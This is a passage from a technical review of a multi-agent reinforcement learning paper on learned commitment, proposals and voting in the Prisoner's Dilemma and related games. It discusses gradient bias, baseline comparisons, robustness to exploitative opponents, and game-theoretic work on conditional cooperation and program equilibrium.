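Either way, the constraint has most of its effect early in training. This fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that agents converge faster when trained with it. These figures weight the penalty and the agent's return equally when λ is 1, as the paper's equation does. The published pseudocode multiplies only the return's gradient by the learning rate, which would give the penalty far more weight.

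The constraint also makes the training less purely selfish, because each proposal policy now learns to reduce the partner's shortfall as well as to serve its own agent. The policy can therefore move away from an exploitative proposal even at a stage when the partner would accept it often enough to make it profitable. Zhu and colleagues argue that the constraint doesn't sacrifice an agent's interests, because the agent can still reject any plan that is bad for it, but this is true only of the votes.

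### Do the gradients count the same effect twice?

Zhu and colleagues describe the gradients in Lemma 5.1 as unbiased, meaning correct on average. But the formulas for votes and proposals combine two methods that can each measure the same effect. One multiplies returns by a score function, and the other uses the slope of a sampled vote. The paper doesn't compare the two, so the check below is independent of it.

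If a fixed joint proposal is worth u to the agent and the disagreement payoff is d, the agent's expected payoff is d + pq(u − d), where p and q are the probabilities that the agent and the other player accept. The exact slope with respect to p is therefore q(u − d). The score term compares the average return after a yes, d + q(u − d), with the average return after a no, d. The difference is q(u − d), so the score term alone gives the exact slope. The second term, [Q(m) − Q(a)] · c′ · ∇c, averages to q(u − d) times the slope of the agent's vote. If the relaxed vote responds to the parameters just as p does, this term adds q(u − d) again and doubles the gradient.

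The paper derives the second term by applying the product rule to a sum over all possible votes. Each vote in this sum is a fixed 0 or 1 and has no slope, so the term is zero and the lemma is correct. The double counting appears when Gumbel-Softmax sampling gives the term a slope.

Relaxed votes don't respond exactly as p does, either. At temperature 1, the average slopes with respect to the score ℓ are as follows:

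| Probability of yes (p) | Exact slope, p(1 − p) | Average slope of the relaxed vote | Both terms together, relative to the exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.250 | 0.167 | 1.7 times |
| **0.9** | 0.090 | 0.105 | 2.2 times |
| **0.99** | 0.0099 | 0.028 | 3.8 times |

At temperature 10 and p = 0.5, the relaxed slope is about 0.025, and the total is 1.1 times the exact gradient. So relaxed sampling is biased, and adding it to the score term makes the estimate too large by an amount that varies with temperature and p. The direction is still right for any one vote, and the agent simply learns faster than the learning rate implies.

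For proposals, the error can change the direction of the gradient. The first score term, R · ∇log φ(own proposal), already includes the partner's reaction, because R is the value after the partner has voted. The terms that pass through the partner's vote count that reaction up to two more times, while the proposal's direct effect on the agent's payoff is counted only once. This biases the agent toward proposals that the partner is likely to accept.

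In the earlier example, the agent's partner proposes C, accepts mutual cooperation with probability a and accepts exploitation with probability b. The exact advantage of proposing C is a − 2b. If the agent proposes C half the time and the relaxed samples pass on the full change in the partner's willingness, each of the two extra terms adds 1.5(a − b), bringing the total to 4a − 5b. When a is 0.9 and b is 0.6, the exact gradient is −0.3, which moves the agent toward proposing D, but the combined formula gives +0.6, which moves it toward proposing C. Under the combined formula, the agent moves toward proposing C once a exceeds 1.25b, instead of 2b.

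This is close to the largest effect the extra terms could have in that example, and at a temperature of 10 the effect would be much weaker. The terms also don't change what agents eventually learn to propose, because once the partner reliably accepts (C, C) and refuses exploitation, the exact gradient also favours proposing C. But they may help agents reach that point before proposals drift too far toward D, in which case some of DCL's success would be due to the bias. Zhu and colleagues compare DCL with and without the constraint, but they don't report a version without these terms, so it is unknown how much the terms contribute.

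## What did the trained agents accept and reject?

Zhu and colleagues trained pairs of agents on the Prisoner's Dilemma with four versions of DCL: centralized and decentralized, each with and without the incentive-compatibility constraint. They ran each version ten times from different random starting points, for 10,000 iterations of 128 games each. The networks were tiny, with two layers and eight units per hidden layer. The exploration bonus fell to zero during training.

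All four versions reached mutual cooperation, with a joint payoff of −2, or −1 for each agent. The decentralized agents' payoffs fluctuated more before settling, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to errors in each agent's early model of its partner. These payoffs are averages over ten runs. A single run stuck in mutual defection would have lowered the joint average to −2.2, so none seems to have got stuck. Ten runs are few, though, and a method that failed a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding in all ten.

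### The learned policies

By the end of training, the probability of proposing C had risen to nearly 1, and the probability of cooperating without a plan had fallen to nearly 0. The votes compare with the best votes from backward induction as follows:

| Joint proposal (own action, partner's action) | Best vote | Learned vote |
|---|---|---|
| **(C, C)** | Yes | Yes, with a probability close to 1 |
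| **(D, C)** | Yes | Yes |
| **(C, D)** | No | No |
| **(D, D)** | Either | Not stated |

The text of the paper reports whether the agents accept or reject (D, C) and (C, D), but not the final probabilities. The agents reject (C, D), and Zhu and colleagues conclude from this that the agents are robust against a partner that always proposes defection. The agents accept (D, C), which means that they would also exploit a partner who agreed to it.

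Zhu and colleagues plotted the votes on all four proposals throughout training, including proposals that had become rare. The graph for (D, D) has a scale from 0 to 0.8, but they don't say where the vote ended up. The strategy they described in their talk would reject (D, D), but they were describing the equilibrium, not the trained agents. Since accepting and rejecting (D, D) give the same payoff, different runs could have ended with different votes. An average of one half, for instance, could mean that every agent votes at random, or that half always accept and the other half always reject.

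The scale on the graph of the proposal policy starts at 0.3, although an untrained agent would propose C about half the time. This suggests that some agents moved toward proposing D before they learned to propose C, as the exact gradients for the first games predict.

### Learners without a way to commit

Zhu and colleagues compared DCL with three other approaches. In one, ordinary self-interested agents played the original Prisoner's Dilemma, with no proposals or votes. Each agent learned separately through proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update. The agents settled on mutual defection within a few iterations.

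Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the original game, so any competent self-interested learner should have defected. The result confirms that the agents needed some way to commit, but it is no evidence that they needed DCL in particular.

### Handing the decision to a mediator

The second approach adds a mediator, a third party that acts for any player who lets it. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a mediator alongside self-interested agents. In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent can cooperate, defect or commit, where committing means letting the mediator choose. Suppose the mediator cooperates for both agents if both commit, and defects for an agent that commits alone. The payoffs are then as follows:

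| | Partner defects | Partner cooperates | Partner commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player defects** | −2, −2 | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |
| **Player cooperates** | −3, 0 | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player commits** | −2, −2 | 0, −3 | −1, −1 |

Committing is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the partner commits too. The mediator does the same job as the flexible lawyers in the divorce example, but it has to learn its strategy.

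Ivanov and colleagues train the mediator to maximize the total payoff of the agents that have committed. If only one agent has committed, the mediator gets the highest payoff for that agent by defecting on its behalf. If both have, mutual cooperation gives a total of −2, compared with −3 when one agent exploits the other and −4 when both defect. A mediator that maximizes this total should therefore learn the strategy in the table.

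In their own experiment, Ivanov and colleagues used payoffs with a stronger temptation to defect: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 7 for a lone defector while the cooperator gets −5. Without a mediator, the agents cooperated less than 1% of the time. When a mediator was available, each agent committed to it in about 96% of games. The mediator cooperated on an agent's behalf about 98% of the time if both agents had committed and about 1% if only one had. Multiplying these rates gives mutual cooperation through the mediator in roughly 89% of games.

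Zhu and colleagues ran the released code on their own payoffs, and this simple mediator produced the second-best results, behind DCL. They don't state in the text how large the gap was.

They also tried a constrained mediator, which did worse and settled on neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection. Ivanov and colleagues had added two constraints to make committing worthwhile: an agent that commits should do at least as well as it would on its own, and an agent that stays out should do no better than it would by committing.

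The second constraint matters in games with more players. In a public goods game, each player can contribute 1 point to a pool, which is multiplied and shared equally among everyone, including those who contributed nothing. With three players and a multiplier of 2, a simple mediator contributes for any two players who commit. They get 1/3 each, while the third player stays out and gets 4/3, more than the 1 point it would get by joining. The constrained mediator contributes only about three-quarters of the time when just two players have committed. That lowers the outsider's payoff to 1 and removes the advantage of staying out. In a ten-player version, Ivanov and colleagues found an average payoff of 0.005 with the simple mediator and 0.827 with the constrained one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

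The constraints are unnecessary in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, because the simple mediator's best strategy already satisfies both. So the constrained mediator's failure must have come from the training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that inaccurate value estimates distorted the constraints, and that the training kept changing the weight on them, which kept changing the mediator's objective.

The constrained mediator puts an extra weight w on an agent's own payoff when choosing that agent's action. This could do damage by leading the mediator to defect. When both agents have committed, cooperating on behalf of one lowers its payoff by 1 point and raises its partner's by 2, so the total rises by 1. With the extra weight, the gain is 2 − (1 + w), or 1 − w, so the mediator should defect if w is above 1. Training raises w whenever agents do better on their own. This can easily happen early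 on, because defecting against a partner whose mediator still acts at random earns −1 on average, while committing alongside that partner earns −1.5. If the mediator then learns to defect for everyone, both options earn −2 and nothing brings w back down. Zhu and colleagues don't report the weights, so this is only a possible explanation.

### Paying each other to cooperate

The third approach changes the payoffs. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell let agents agree to contracts that transfer reward between them under conditions fixed in advance. The transfers are binding, but the agents remain free to choose their actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two agents could agree that whoever defects gives the other 1.5 points. If both defect, the transfers cancel out.

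| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Player defects** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperation is now the dominant action, as it would be with any payment above 1 point. Both players gain by signing because each gets −1 instead of −2.

Zhu and colleagues tested this idea with an algorithm called multi-objective contract augmentation learning (MOCA), in which agents learn what transfers to make. The MOCA agents ended up in mutual defection within a few iterations. According to the paper, MOCA can't find a contract that everyone accepts unless somebody first chooses a suitable range of contracts and adds hand-crafted rules. Acceptable contracts do exist for these payoffs, so either the search missed them or the range of contracts on offer excluded them. Zhu and colleagues also object to reward transfers in general, because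 changing agents' incentives may not be feasible in practice.

### Was it a fair comparison?

| Method | What an agent can do | Result in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| **DCL** | Propose an action, vote on the plan, act freely if it fails | Mutual cooperation |
| **Independent learners** | Cooperate or defect | Mutual defection |
| **Simple mediator** | Cooperate, defect or let the mediator choose | Second-best payoffs |
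| **Constrained mediator** | Cooperate, defect or let the mediator choose | No stable outcome |
| **MOCA** | Agree on transfers, then cooperate or defect | Mutual defection |

Each method in the table combines a learning algorithm with its own game rules, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. DCL may have won because it learns better or because proposals and votes make the game easier. Putting ordinary PPO learners into the Markov commitment game would be an obvious test, but Zhu and colleagues don't report doing this. Such learners could in principle discover the right votes, because the exact gradient for a vote depends only on the agent's own payoffs and on how often its partner accepts. It is less clear whether they would do so before their proposals drifted toward D.

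All the methods used the same learning rates, batch size and network size, though these may suit some methods better than others. According to the listed settings, DCL and the mediators had an exploration bonus, but the independent learners and MOCA did not. More exploration wouldn't have changed the equilibrium for the independent learners, but it might have helped MOCA, whose agents have to try contracts before they can learn which ones are worth signing.

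The mediator method needs a third party trained for the agents' joint benefit, and MOCA needs rewards that agents can transfer. DCL needs neither, but it needs an environment that enforces agreements, and its centralized version gives agents access to each other's policies during training. The experiment still shows that proposals, votes and enforcement can be enough for learning agents to cooperate.

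### Longer games

Zhu and colleagues next tested DCL on a game in which two agents start at opposite ends of a row of four squares and move one square forward or backward on each of 16 turns. An agent that moves backward from its starting square stays where it is. On every turn, each square that an agent has advanced gives it 1 point and takes 2 from its partner, the same trade-off as defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two agents that stay on their starting squares get 0 points each per turn, while two that have crossed to the opposite ends get −3 each. The DCL agents gradually learned to stay on their starting squares, and agents trained with the other methods did not.

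Another game offers no deal that would help both players in a single step:

| | Partner plays A₁ | Partner plays A₂ |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays A₁** | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| **Player plays A₂** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A₂ is the dominant action, and two players who choose it get 0 each. If a one-step plan gives one player 2, the other gets −1 and should vote no. But if they take turns playing A₁, each gains 1 point every two steps, or 8 points over the game's 16 steps before discounting. Zhu and colleagues extended DCL so that agents could propose and vote on plans covering several steps, and the agents learned to alternate.

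The multi-step plans gave DCL an important advantage over methods restricted to one step at a time. Ivanov and colleagues had also let agents commit to their mediator for several steps at once, and found that this made cooperation easier in a repeated public goods game. Zhu and colleagues don't list such an option among the settings for the mediator baseline.

### More than two players

The last test was a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5 and between 2 and 10 players. Zhu and colleagues ran DCL with the incentive-compatibility constraint five times for each group size. Every player still had to accept a plan, and the number of possible joint proposals rose from 4 with two players to 1,024 with ten. The agents still agreed on a plan more than 99% of the time in every case, but the run time rose from 4 to 32 hours.

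Agreement didn't always mean that everyone contributed. If the pool is shared equally, each contribution adds 0.5 to the joint payoff, because it costs 1 point and returns 1.5 to the group. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out the division by the number of players, but the reported payoffs fit only if the pool is divided.) Assuming that each player contributes either everything or nothing, the joint payoff reveals how many contributed:

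| Players | Run time (hours) | Joint payoff | Joint payoff if all contribute | Implied number of contributors | Fewest contributors who would each gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 4 | 0.997 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| **3** | 7 | 1.491 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3 |
| **5** | 12 | 1.989 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4 |
| **10** | 32 | 3.659 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 7 |

The last column compares a contributor's payoff with the 0 that everyone gets if the plan fails and nobody contributes. With five players, for instance, each contributor gets 0.2 if the plan has four contributors, but loses 0.1 if it has only three and so should vote no.

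Zhu and colleagues describe these results as high social welfare and say that most agents learned to propose contributing. The calculation also shows that, in every group, the number of contributors was at or just above the minimum needed for contributors to accept the plan. Everyone agreed to let the remaining players free ride. A third action exposed the same weakness in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a ten-player plan with seven contributors, each contributor would gain 0.05 and each free rider 1.05.

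## Can an opponent that defects exploit them?

Zhu and colleagues claim that DCL agents are robust against malicious opponents who always propose defection. They infer this from the learned policies. A trained agent rejects (C, D) and defects when no plan is in force, so it should reject a defector's plan and then defect as well. They repeated the claim in their talk, but did not report a match against such an opponent in either the talk or the paper. Zhu's publication list includes no follow-up test of the DCL agents.

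The inference is reasonable in a one-round game, because an agent's six probabilities fully determine how it behaves toward a defector. Anyone who knew them could work out the result of a match without playing it. But Zhu and colleagues don't give the final probability of accepting (C, D), and even a small one would lower the agent's expected payoff.

### Why call constant defection irrational?

Voting makes constant defection "irrational", even though defection is the dominant action in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. Against the strategy from the proof of Proposition 4.1, an opponent that proposes D gets at most −2 when it could have had −1.

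However, this depends on the partner. Proposing D can benefit an opponent whose partner accepts everything, and no strategy earns more than −2 against a partner who rejects everything and then defects. An opponent who had only met partners like these would have no reason to stop defecting.

A malicious opponent can reduce the agent's payoff from −1 to −2 while losing only one point itself. No voting rule can prevent this, because the opponent can always defect, but a good strategy can keep the agent's payoff from falling any further.

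### The guarantee of −2

The ideal agent always proposes C, so it only ever votes on (C, C) and (C, D). That leaves three cases:

1. **The opponent proposes D.** The agent sees (C, D) and votes no, so the plan fails however the opponent votes. The agent then defects and gets −2 if the opponent defects too, or 0 if the opponent cooperates.
2. **The opponent proposes C, then refuses to commit and defects.** The plan fails, the agent defects as well, and it gets −2.
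3. **The opponent proposes C and commits.** The agent also votes yes, and the game carries out the plan. The agent gets −1, even if the opponent would have preferred to defect.

The agent never gets less than −2. An opponent that randomises can only produce an average of these results, so the guarantee holds against every opponent, including one that knows the agent's full strategy. The opponent gets at most −1, and only by cooperating.

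The agent also doesn't have to discover what kind of opponent it faces. In repeated play without enforcement, an agent usually loses some payoff while finding this out. *In Trust We Survive* (2026), for example, describes a learning agent that loses some early rounds to constant defectors before it stops cooperating. The third case, however, relies completely on enforcement. If the opponent could break the agreement and defect, the agent would get −3.

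### Allowing for mistakes

Trained agents can only approximate the ideal strategy. Their policy networks end in a softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities that are never exactly 0 or 1. Let e be the probability that the agent wrongly accepts (C, D), and let d be the probability that it cooperates after a disagreement. Suppose the agent proposes C, and its opponent proposes D, always commits, and defects whenever it is free to. There are three possible results:

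- With probability e, the agent accepts the plan and gets −3.
- With probability (1 − e)d, it rejects the plan but then cooperates, and again gets −3.
- With probability (1 − e)(1 − d), it rejects the plan and defects, and gets −2.

The agent's average payoff is therefore:

−2 − e − (1 − e)d

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent mistakenly accepted (C, D) 5% of the time and cooperated after 2% of disagreements. Its average payoff would be −2 − 0.05 − 0.95 × 0.02 = −2.069. The opponent would get 0 in 6.9% of games and −2 in the rest, for an average of −1.862.

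This opponent is the worst the agent could meet. An opponent that refuses to commit can profit only from the agent's mistaken actions, so the agent gets at least −2 − d, or −2.02 in the example. An agent that sometimes proposes D itself does no worse, because accepting (D, D) gives it −2 and rejecting (D, D) gives it at least −2 − d.

The shortfall below −2 equals the probability that the agent cooperates with a defector. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering* (2025) uses the same measure, called the "exploitability rate", for language models that play the repeated game. If the rate is r, the agent averages −2 − r and the opponent averages −2 + 2r. An opponent that could reliably get −1 by cooperating would gain by defecting only if r were above one half. An agent with a small r therefore loses a little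 to an opponent that always defects, but it gives a self-interested opponent no reason to defect.

An average over several agents can hide one that accepts (C, D) far more often than the others. If the average e is 0.05, every agent might accept (C, D) 5% of the time, or one agent in ten might accept it half the time while the other nine never do. If d is zero, that one agent would average −2.5 against a committed defector, and the defector would average −1, as much as it could get by cooperating.

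### Unfair plans that are better than disagreement

Over several rounds, even an agent that makes no mistakes can agree to an unfair plan, because the plan can still be better for it than disagreement. In a single round with only C and D to choose from, any plan that exploits the agent is worse for it than disagreement.

Suppose the players vote once on a plan for three rounds. The agent proposes to cooperate throughout, while its partner proposes to defect once and then cooperate twice.

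| | Agent | Partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Round 1: (C, D)** | −3 | 0 |
| **Round 2: (C, C)** | −1 | −1 |
| **Round 3: (C, C)** | −1 | −1 |
| **Total if both accept** | −5 | −2 |
| **Total if either refuses and both defect** | −6 | −6 |

The agent should accept, because −5 is better than the −6 it would get by refusing. If both players cooperated in all three rounds, each would get −3, so the defection gives the partner one point more and the agent two points less. In a plan of n rounds where the partner defects k times, the agent gets −n − 2k if it accepts and −2n if it refuses, so it should accept as long as k is less than half of n. In a ten-round plan, the partner could defect four times and the agent should still accept, getting −18 while the partner gets −6.

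The partner's advantage depends on the players committing to all three rounds at once. If they could vote again after the first round and agree on (C, C) for the other two, refusing the original plan would give the agent −2 − 1 − 1 = −4, and it should refuse. Discounting also matters, because the agent makes its sacrifice first. With a discount factor of γ, accepting the three-round plan is better than three rounds of mutual defection only if γ + γ² > 1, which requires γ above about 0.62. Zhu and colleagues used 0.99 in their longer games.

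Zhu and colleagues tried multi-step plans only in the game where the agents learned to alternate between A₁ and A₂, which splits the benefit equally. In principle, the agents could also have accepted an unequal plan. If one player had the better role in three steps out of five, it would get 4 points and its partner would get 1, and both would do better than the 0 they get without a plan. But an unequal plan needs at least five steps to benefit both players, and Zhu and colleagues don't give the length of their plans, so the agents may have passed up unequal deals or may never have had the chance to make one.

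### Reading the rare votes

The easiest missing test is to check how agents respond to proposals they rarely see by the end of training. Zhu and colleagues have released their code, so anyone could train the agents again, enter (C, D) into each agent's commitment policy and read off e. The action policy gives d, and the formula above then gives the agent's worst-case average. Researchers should report these numbers separately for each agent. They should also train well past 10,000 iterations to see whether e rises again once (C, D) has almost disappeared.

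Longer games leave far more situations untested. In the grid game, two agents on a row of four squares can be arranged in 16 ways. Each arrangement allows four joint proposals, so an agent might have to vote in 64 different situations. Two agents that have learned to stay on their starting squares face the same situation in nearly every turn, but an opponent that kept advancing would force the agent into the others. Once that opponent had crossed the row, the agent would get −6 per turn if it was still on its starting square and −3 if it had also crossed. An agent that hadn't learned how to respond could therefore lose an extra three points per turn.

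The test would place a trained agent in each of the 64 situations and compare its vote with the best vote, which a computer can calculate exactly for such a small game. It would also check the agent's free action in each of the 16 arrangements. The robustness claim is based on the one-round game, where a defector can't lead the agent into an unfamiliar state.

### Training with a defector

A second test would replace the agent's usual DCL partner in some of the training games with a fixed program that proposes D, votes yes and defects whenever it can. The program votes yes because an agent can't learn to refuse if its partner always refuses first.

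If half the training games used this program, (C, D) would remain common even after the agent had learned to propose C. For an agent that proposed C 99% of the time and accepted (C, D) with probability 0.1, the exact gradient for the vote would be about −0.045, more than fifty times the −0.0008 calculated earlier for two agents that have mostly learned to cooperate. The agent should therefore make fewer mistakes against defectors.

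The effect on cooperation is harder to predict. An agent that played only against the program would never vote on (C, C). It would also have no reason to propose C, because once it had learned to refuse and defect, every proposal would earn −2. So the test needs to measure not only e and d but also how often the agent still reaches mutual cooperation with an ordinary partner.

One experiment suggests that more varied partners needn't harm cooperation. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models on repeated games without binding agreements, using a method that takes the other player's interests into account. The models played against both their current and their earlier versions. In a game about dividing items, they averaged about 111 points per round. Without the earlier versions, the average fell to about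 83, roughly what two constant defectors get from each other. Earlier versions of a DCL agent would also add variety, since they still propose D fairly often.

### An opponent that adapts

A third test would freeze the trained agent and train a new opponent to earn as much as possible against it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues developed this approach in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020) for games too large to calculate the best reply exactly. Their method learned to exploit even an agent trained with AlphaZero, DeepMind's algorithm for learning board games. Freezing the agent makes the opponent's task easier because the opponent then faces a stationary problem that a small network can handle, as *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) points out in a study of a poker-like game.

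In the one-round game, the formula covers every possible opponent, so an opponent can't do more harm to a frozen agent by adapting. An agent that is still learning is also partly protected. No opponent can make (C, D) worth accepting, because −3 is the lowest payoff in the game, or make cooperation without a plan better than defection. The exact gradients can therefore never push e or d upward. An opponent could still stop the agent from learning by always voting no, and it might raise e indirectly through the network that all four votes share.

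An adaptive opponent would be much more informative when plans cover several rounds, since it might discover the D, C, C proposal. The test should then compare the agent's total with −6 and −3. A total below −6 would mean the agent had accepted something worse than disagreement, or had cooperated after refusing. A total between −6 and −3 could mean it had accepted an unfair deal.

Testing an agent only against constant defectors can miss ways to exploit it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example using tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. With the example's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.6, an opponent earns 7.5 by always cooperating with tit-for-tat and 6.5 by always defecting, but about 7.8 by alternating between defection and cooperation.

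Piche and colleagues tested their trained models against constant defectors and against newly trained opponents. In the item-dividing game, their models got 82.0 against constant defectors, who got 86.5, while players who always cooperated got 68.3 to the defectors' 141.7. They trained the new opponents in a game where each player had to tell the other how much it valued some coins. An opponent trained against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI language model, began to exploit it after about 50 training steps, sometimes by misstating which player valued the coins more. The opponents trained against frozen copies of the team's own models learned to cooperate.

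A failed attempt at exploitation is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better opponent might have succeeded. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) therefore treats its result as a lower bound on how exploitable an agent is, and keeps the best of three opponents trained in different ways. Piche and colleagues likewise describe their evidence as empirical, and note that a worst-case guarantee is hard to define when one player's gain isn't simply the other's loss. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, −2 is a clear standard, but over several rounds an agent can score −5, which meets the corresponding standard of −6, while its partner gets −2.

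## Would they exploit a partner that always cooperates?

The trained agents vote yes on (D, C), a plan in which only their partner cooperates. But that plan comes up only if an agent proposes D, and by the end of training the agents nearly always propose C. So whether they exploit a partner that always cooperates depends on how that partner votes and whether the agents are still learning.

| Partner | Trained agent | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
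|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposes C and votes yes** | Proposes C and votes yes | −1 | −1 |
| **Proposes C, votes no, then cooperates anyway** | Proposes C, votes yes, then defects | 0 | −3 |
| **Proposes C and votes yes on everything, while the agent goes on learning** | Learns to propose D | 0 | −3 |

Zhu and colleagues describe matches only between DCL agents, so these results come from the learned policies and the payoffs, not from an experiment.

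A partner that commits is almost safe from a trained agent. If the agent still proposes D in 1% of games, it averages −0.99 per game and its partner −1.02.

A partner that cooperates without committing gets the worst payoff in the game, because the agent defects after every failed plan, regardless of how it voted on (D, C). The flexible lawyer in the divorce example treats an unrepresented spouse the same way. The partner could protect itself by voting yes on (C, C), and would lose nothing by doing so, since it was going to cooperate anyway.

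### If the agent goes on learning

If the partner proposes C, accepts every plan and cooperates when there is no plan, the agent can get 0 instead of −1 by proposing D, or by voting no on (C, C) and then defecting. Further training pushes it toward both. If the agent starts out proposing C 99% of the time and accepting (C, C) 99% of the time, the exact gradient for each score is about 0.01, roughly twelve times as strong as the late-training signal for refusing (C, D).

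An agent that learned to reject (C, C) this way would do badly with other partners. Against another trained agent, it would get −2 instead of −1.

Mixing the partners can prevent this exploitation. Let s be the share of unconditional cooperators, with the rest being ordinary trained agents. Proposing D earns 0 from the unconditional cooperators and −2 from the others, for an average of −2 + 2s. Voting no on (C, C) and then defecting earns the same. Proposing C and voting yes earns −1 from everyone, which is better when s is below one half. The agent then cooperates with the unconditional cooperators too, because both kinds of partner propose C and it can't tell them apart in time.

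### Agents that recognise each other

An agent that can tell its partners apart can treat each kind differently. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier used such agents to ask how it could be rational to restrain the pursuit of one's own interest. His answer is the constrained maximizer, which Chiotis (2012), in *Morals by Convention*, describes as an agent that restrains itself provided the others it deals with are disposed to do the same. A straightforward maximizer takes the action with the higher payoff, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is D.

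If everybody's disposition is visible, two constrained maximizers get −1 each, and every other pairing gets −2 each. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, describes the advantage of being able to hold back as having more chances to benefit from cooperation. McClennen (2009), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, summarises the conclusion: under certain conditions, it is rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme, even when another action would bring more utility.

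The argument can survive some mistakes. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers, p the probability that two of them recognise each other, and q the probability that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximizer for its own kind. The averages are:

- Constrained maximizer: −2 + rp − (1 − r)q
- Straightforward maximizer: −2 + 2rq

Constraint is advantageous if p/q is greater than 1 + 1/r, where p is how often constrained agents recognise each other, q is how often they are fooled by an impostor, and r is the constrained share of the population. If half the population is constrained, p must be more than three times q. The Markov commitment game has no such requirement, because it enforces the plan whatever the partner's disposition.

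It is less clear how a constrained maximizer should treat an unconditional cooperator, which will cooperate but isn't similarly disposed, since it would also cooperate with a defector. Peter Danielson, who wrote agents of this kind as computer programs in *Artificial Morality* (1992), distinguished two rules. A conditional cooperator cooperates with anyone who will cooperate with it. A reciprocal cooperator does so only if its own cooperation is sufficient and necessary to get the partner's. An unconditional cooperator would cooperate in any case, so the reciprocal cooperator defects and gets 0, while the conditional cooperator cooperates and gets −1. The two rules do equally well against each other, against copies of themselves and against constant defectors. In a population of these types, the reciprocal cooperator's average payoff is therefore higher than the conditional cooperator's by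 the share of unconditional cooperators.

Koons argues that Gauthier's case for constraint shows why it is rational to be trustworthy in reciprocal exchanges, but not yet why it is rational to be just, in the sense of giving others a fair share. A reciprocal cooperator that defects on an unconditional cooperator has broken no agreement, so it can be trustworthy without being just. The same is true of a DCL agent that defects on a partner who declined to commit.

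Chiotis objects that Gauthier never explains how agents come to internalise the disposition. DCL explains how agents can learn to cooperate, but it doesn't answer this objection. Once a plan passes, the game carries it out, so a DCL agent never has to resist a temptation to defect.

### Programs that compare their code

A computer program can show its disposition by making its code readable. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a game in which each player submits a program, each program reads the other's code, and the programs then choose the actions. He called an equilibrium of this game a program equilibrium. In the basic example, a program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise it defects. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces this example to R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J.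 V. Howard in 1988.

If both players submit this program, each gets −1. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most −2, so neither player gains by switching. The code serves as a conditional commitment device, as in the theorem by Kalai and colleagues.

The weakness of cooperating only with an identical program is that adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect, as Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this program CliqueBot and compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but would have to work out in advance which programs belong on it.

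A program could instead simulate its opponent and copy the resulting action, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its action. When two of these programs play each other, the chain of simulations ends after 1/ε steps on average. It always ends in cooperation, which each program in the chain then copies, so both players cooperate. However, the program also cooperates with a constant defector with probability ε. As with a trained agent's mistakes, an opponent gains by defecting on it only if ε is above one half.

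### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead of exact matching or simulation. Their program FairBot searches for a proof, in the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. If those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so it always gets at least −2.

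FairBot cooperates when it plays against itself, although mutual defection may also seem possible. Barasz and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with the proof.

1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so if A is provable, B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
2. A proof of "A and B" would supply a proof of each. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. The axioms are strong enough to establish this from the code alone.
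3. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that if such a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S.
4. "A and B" is therefore provable. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

By Löb's theorem, proving that a proof of S would make S true is enough to prove S. This is surprising because such a conditional is ordinarily no reason to believe S. The theorem breaks the tie between cooperation and defection in favor of cooperation, because FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof of cooperation and never looks for a proof of defection.

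No real program can search through infinitely many proofs. Barasz and colleagues note that a version that limits proof length behaves the same way if the limit is high enough, and Critch extended the result to these bounded programs.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, because CooperateBot's cooperation is easy to prove. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a waste of payoff, so they wrote PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself, since both meet the two conditions.

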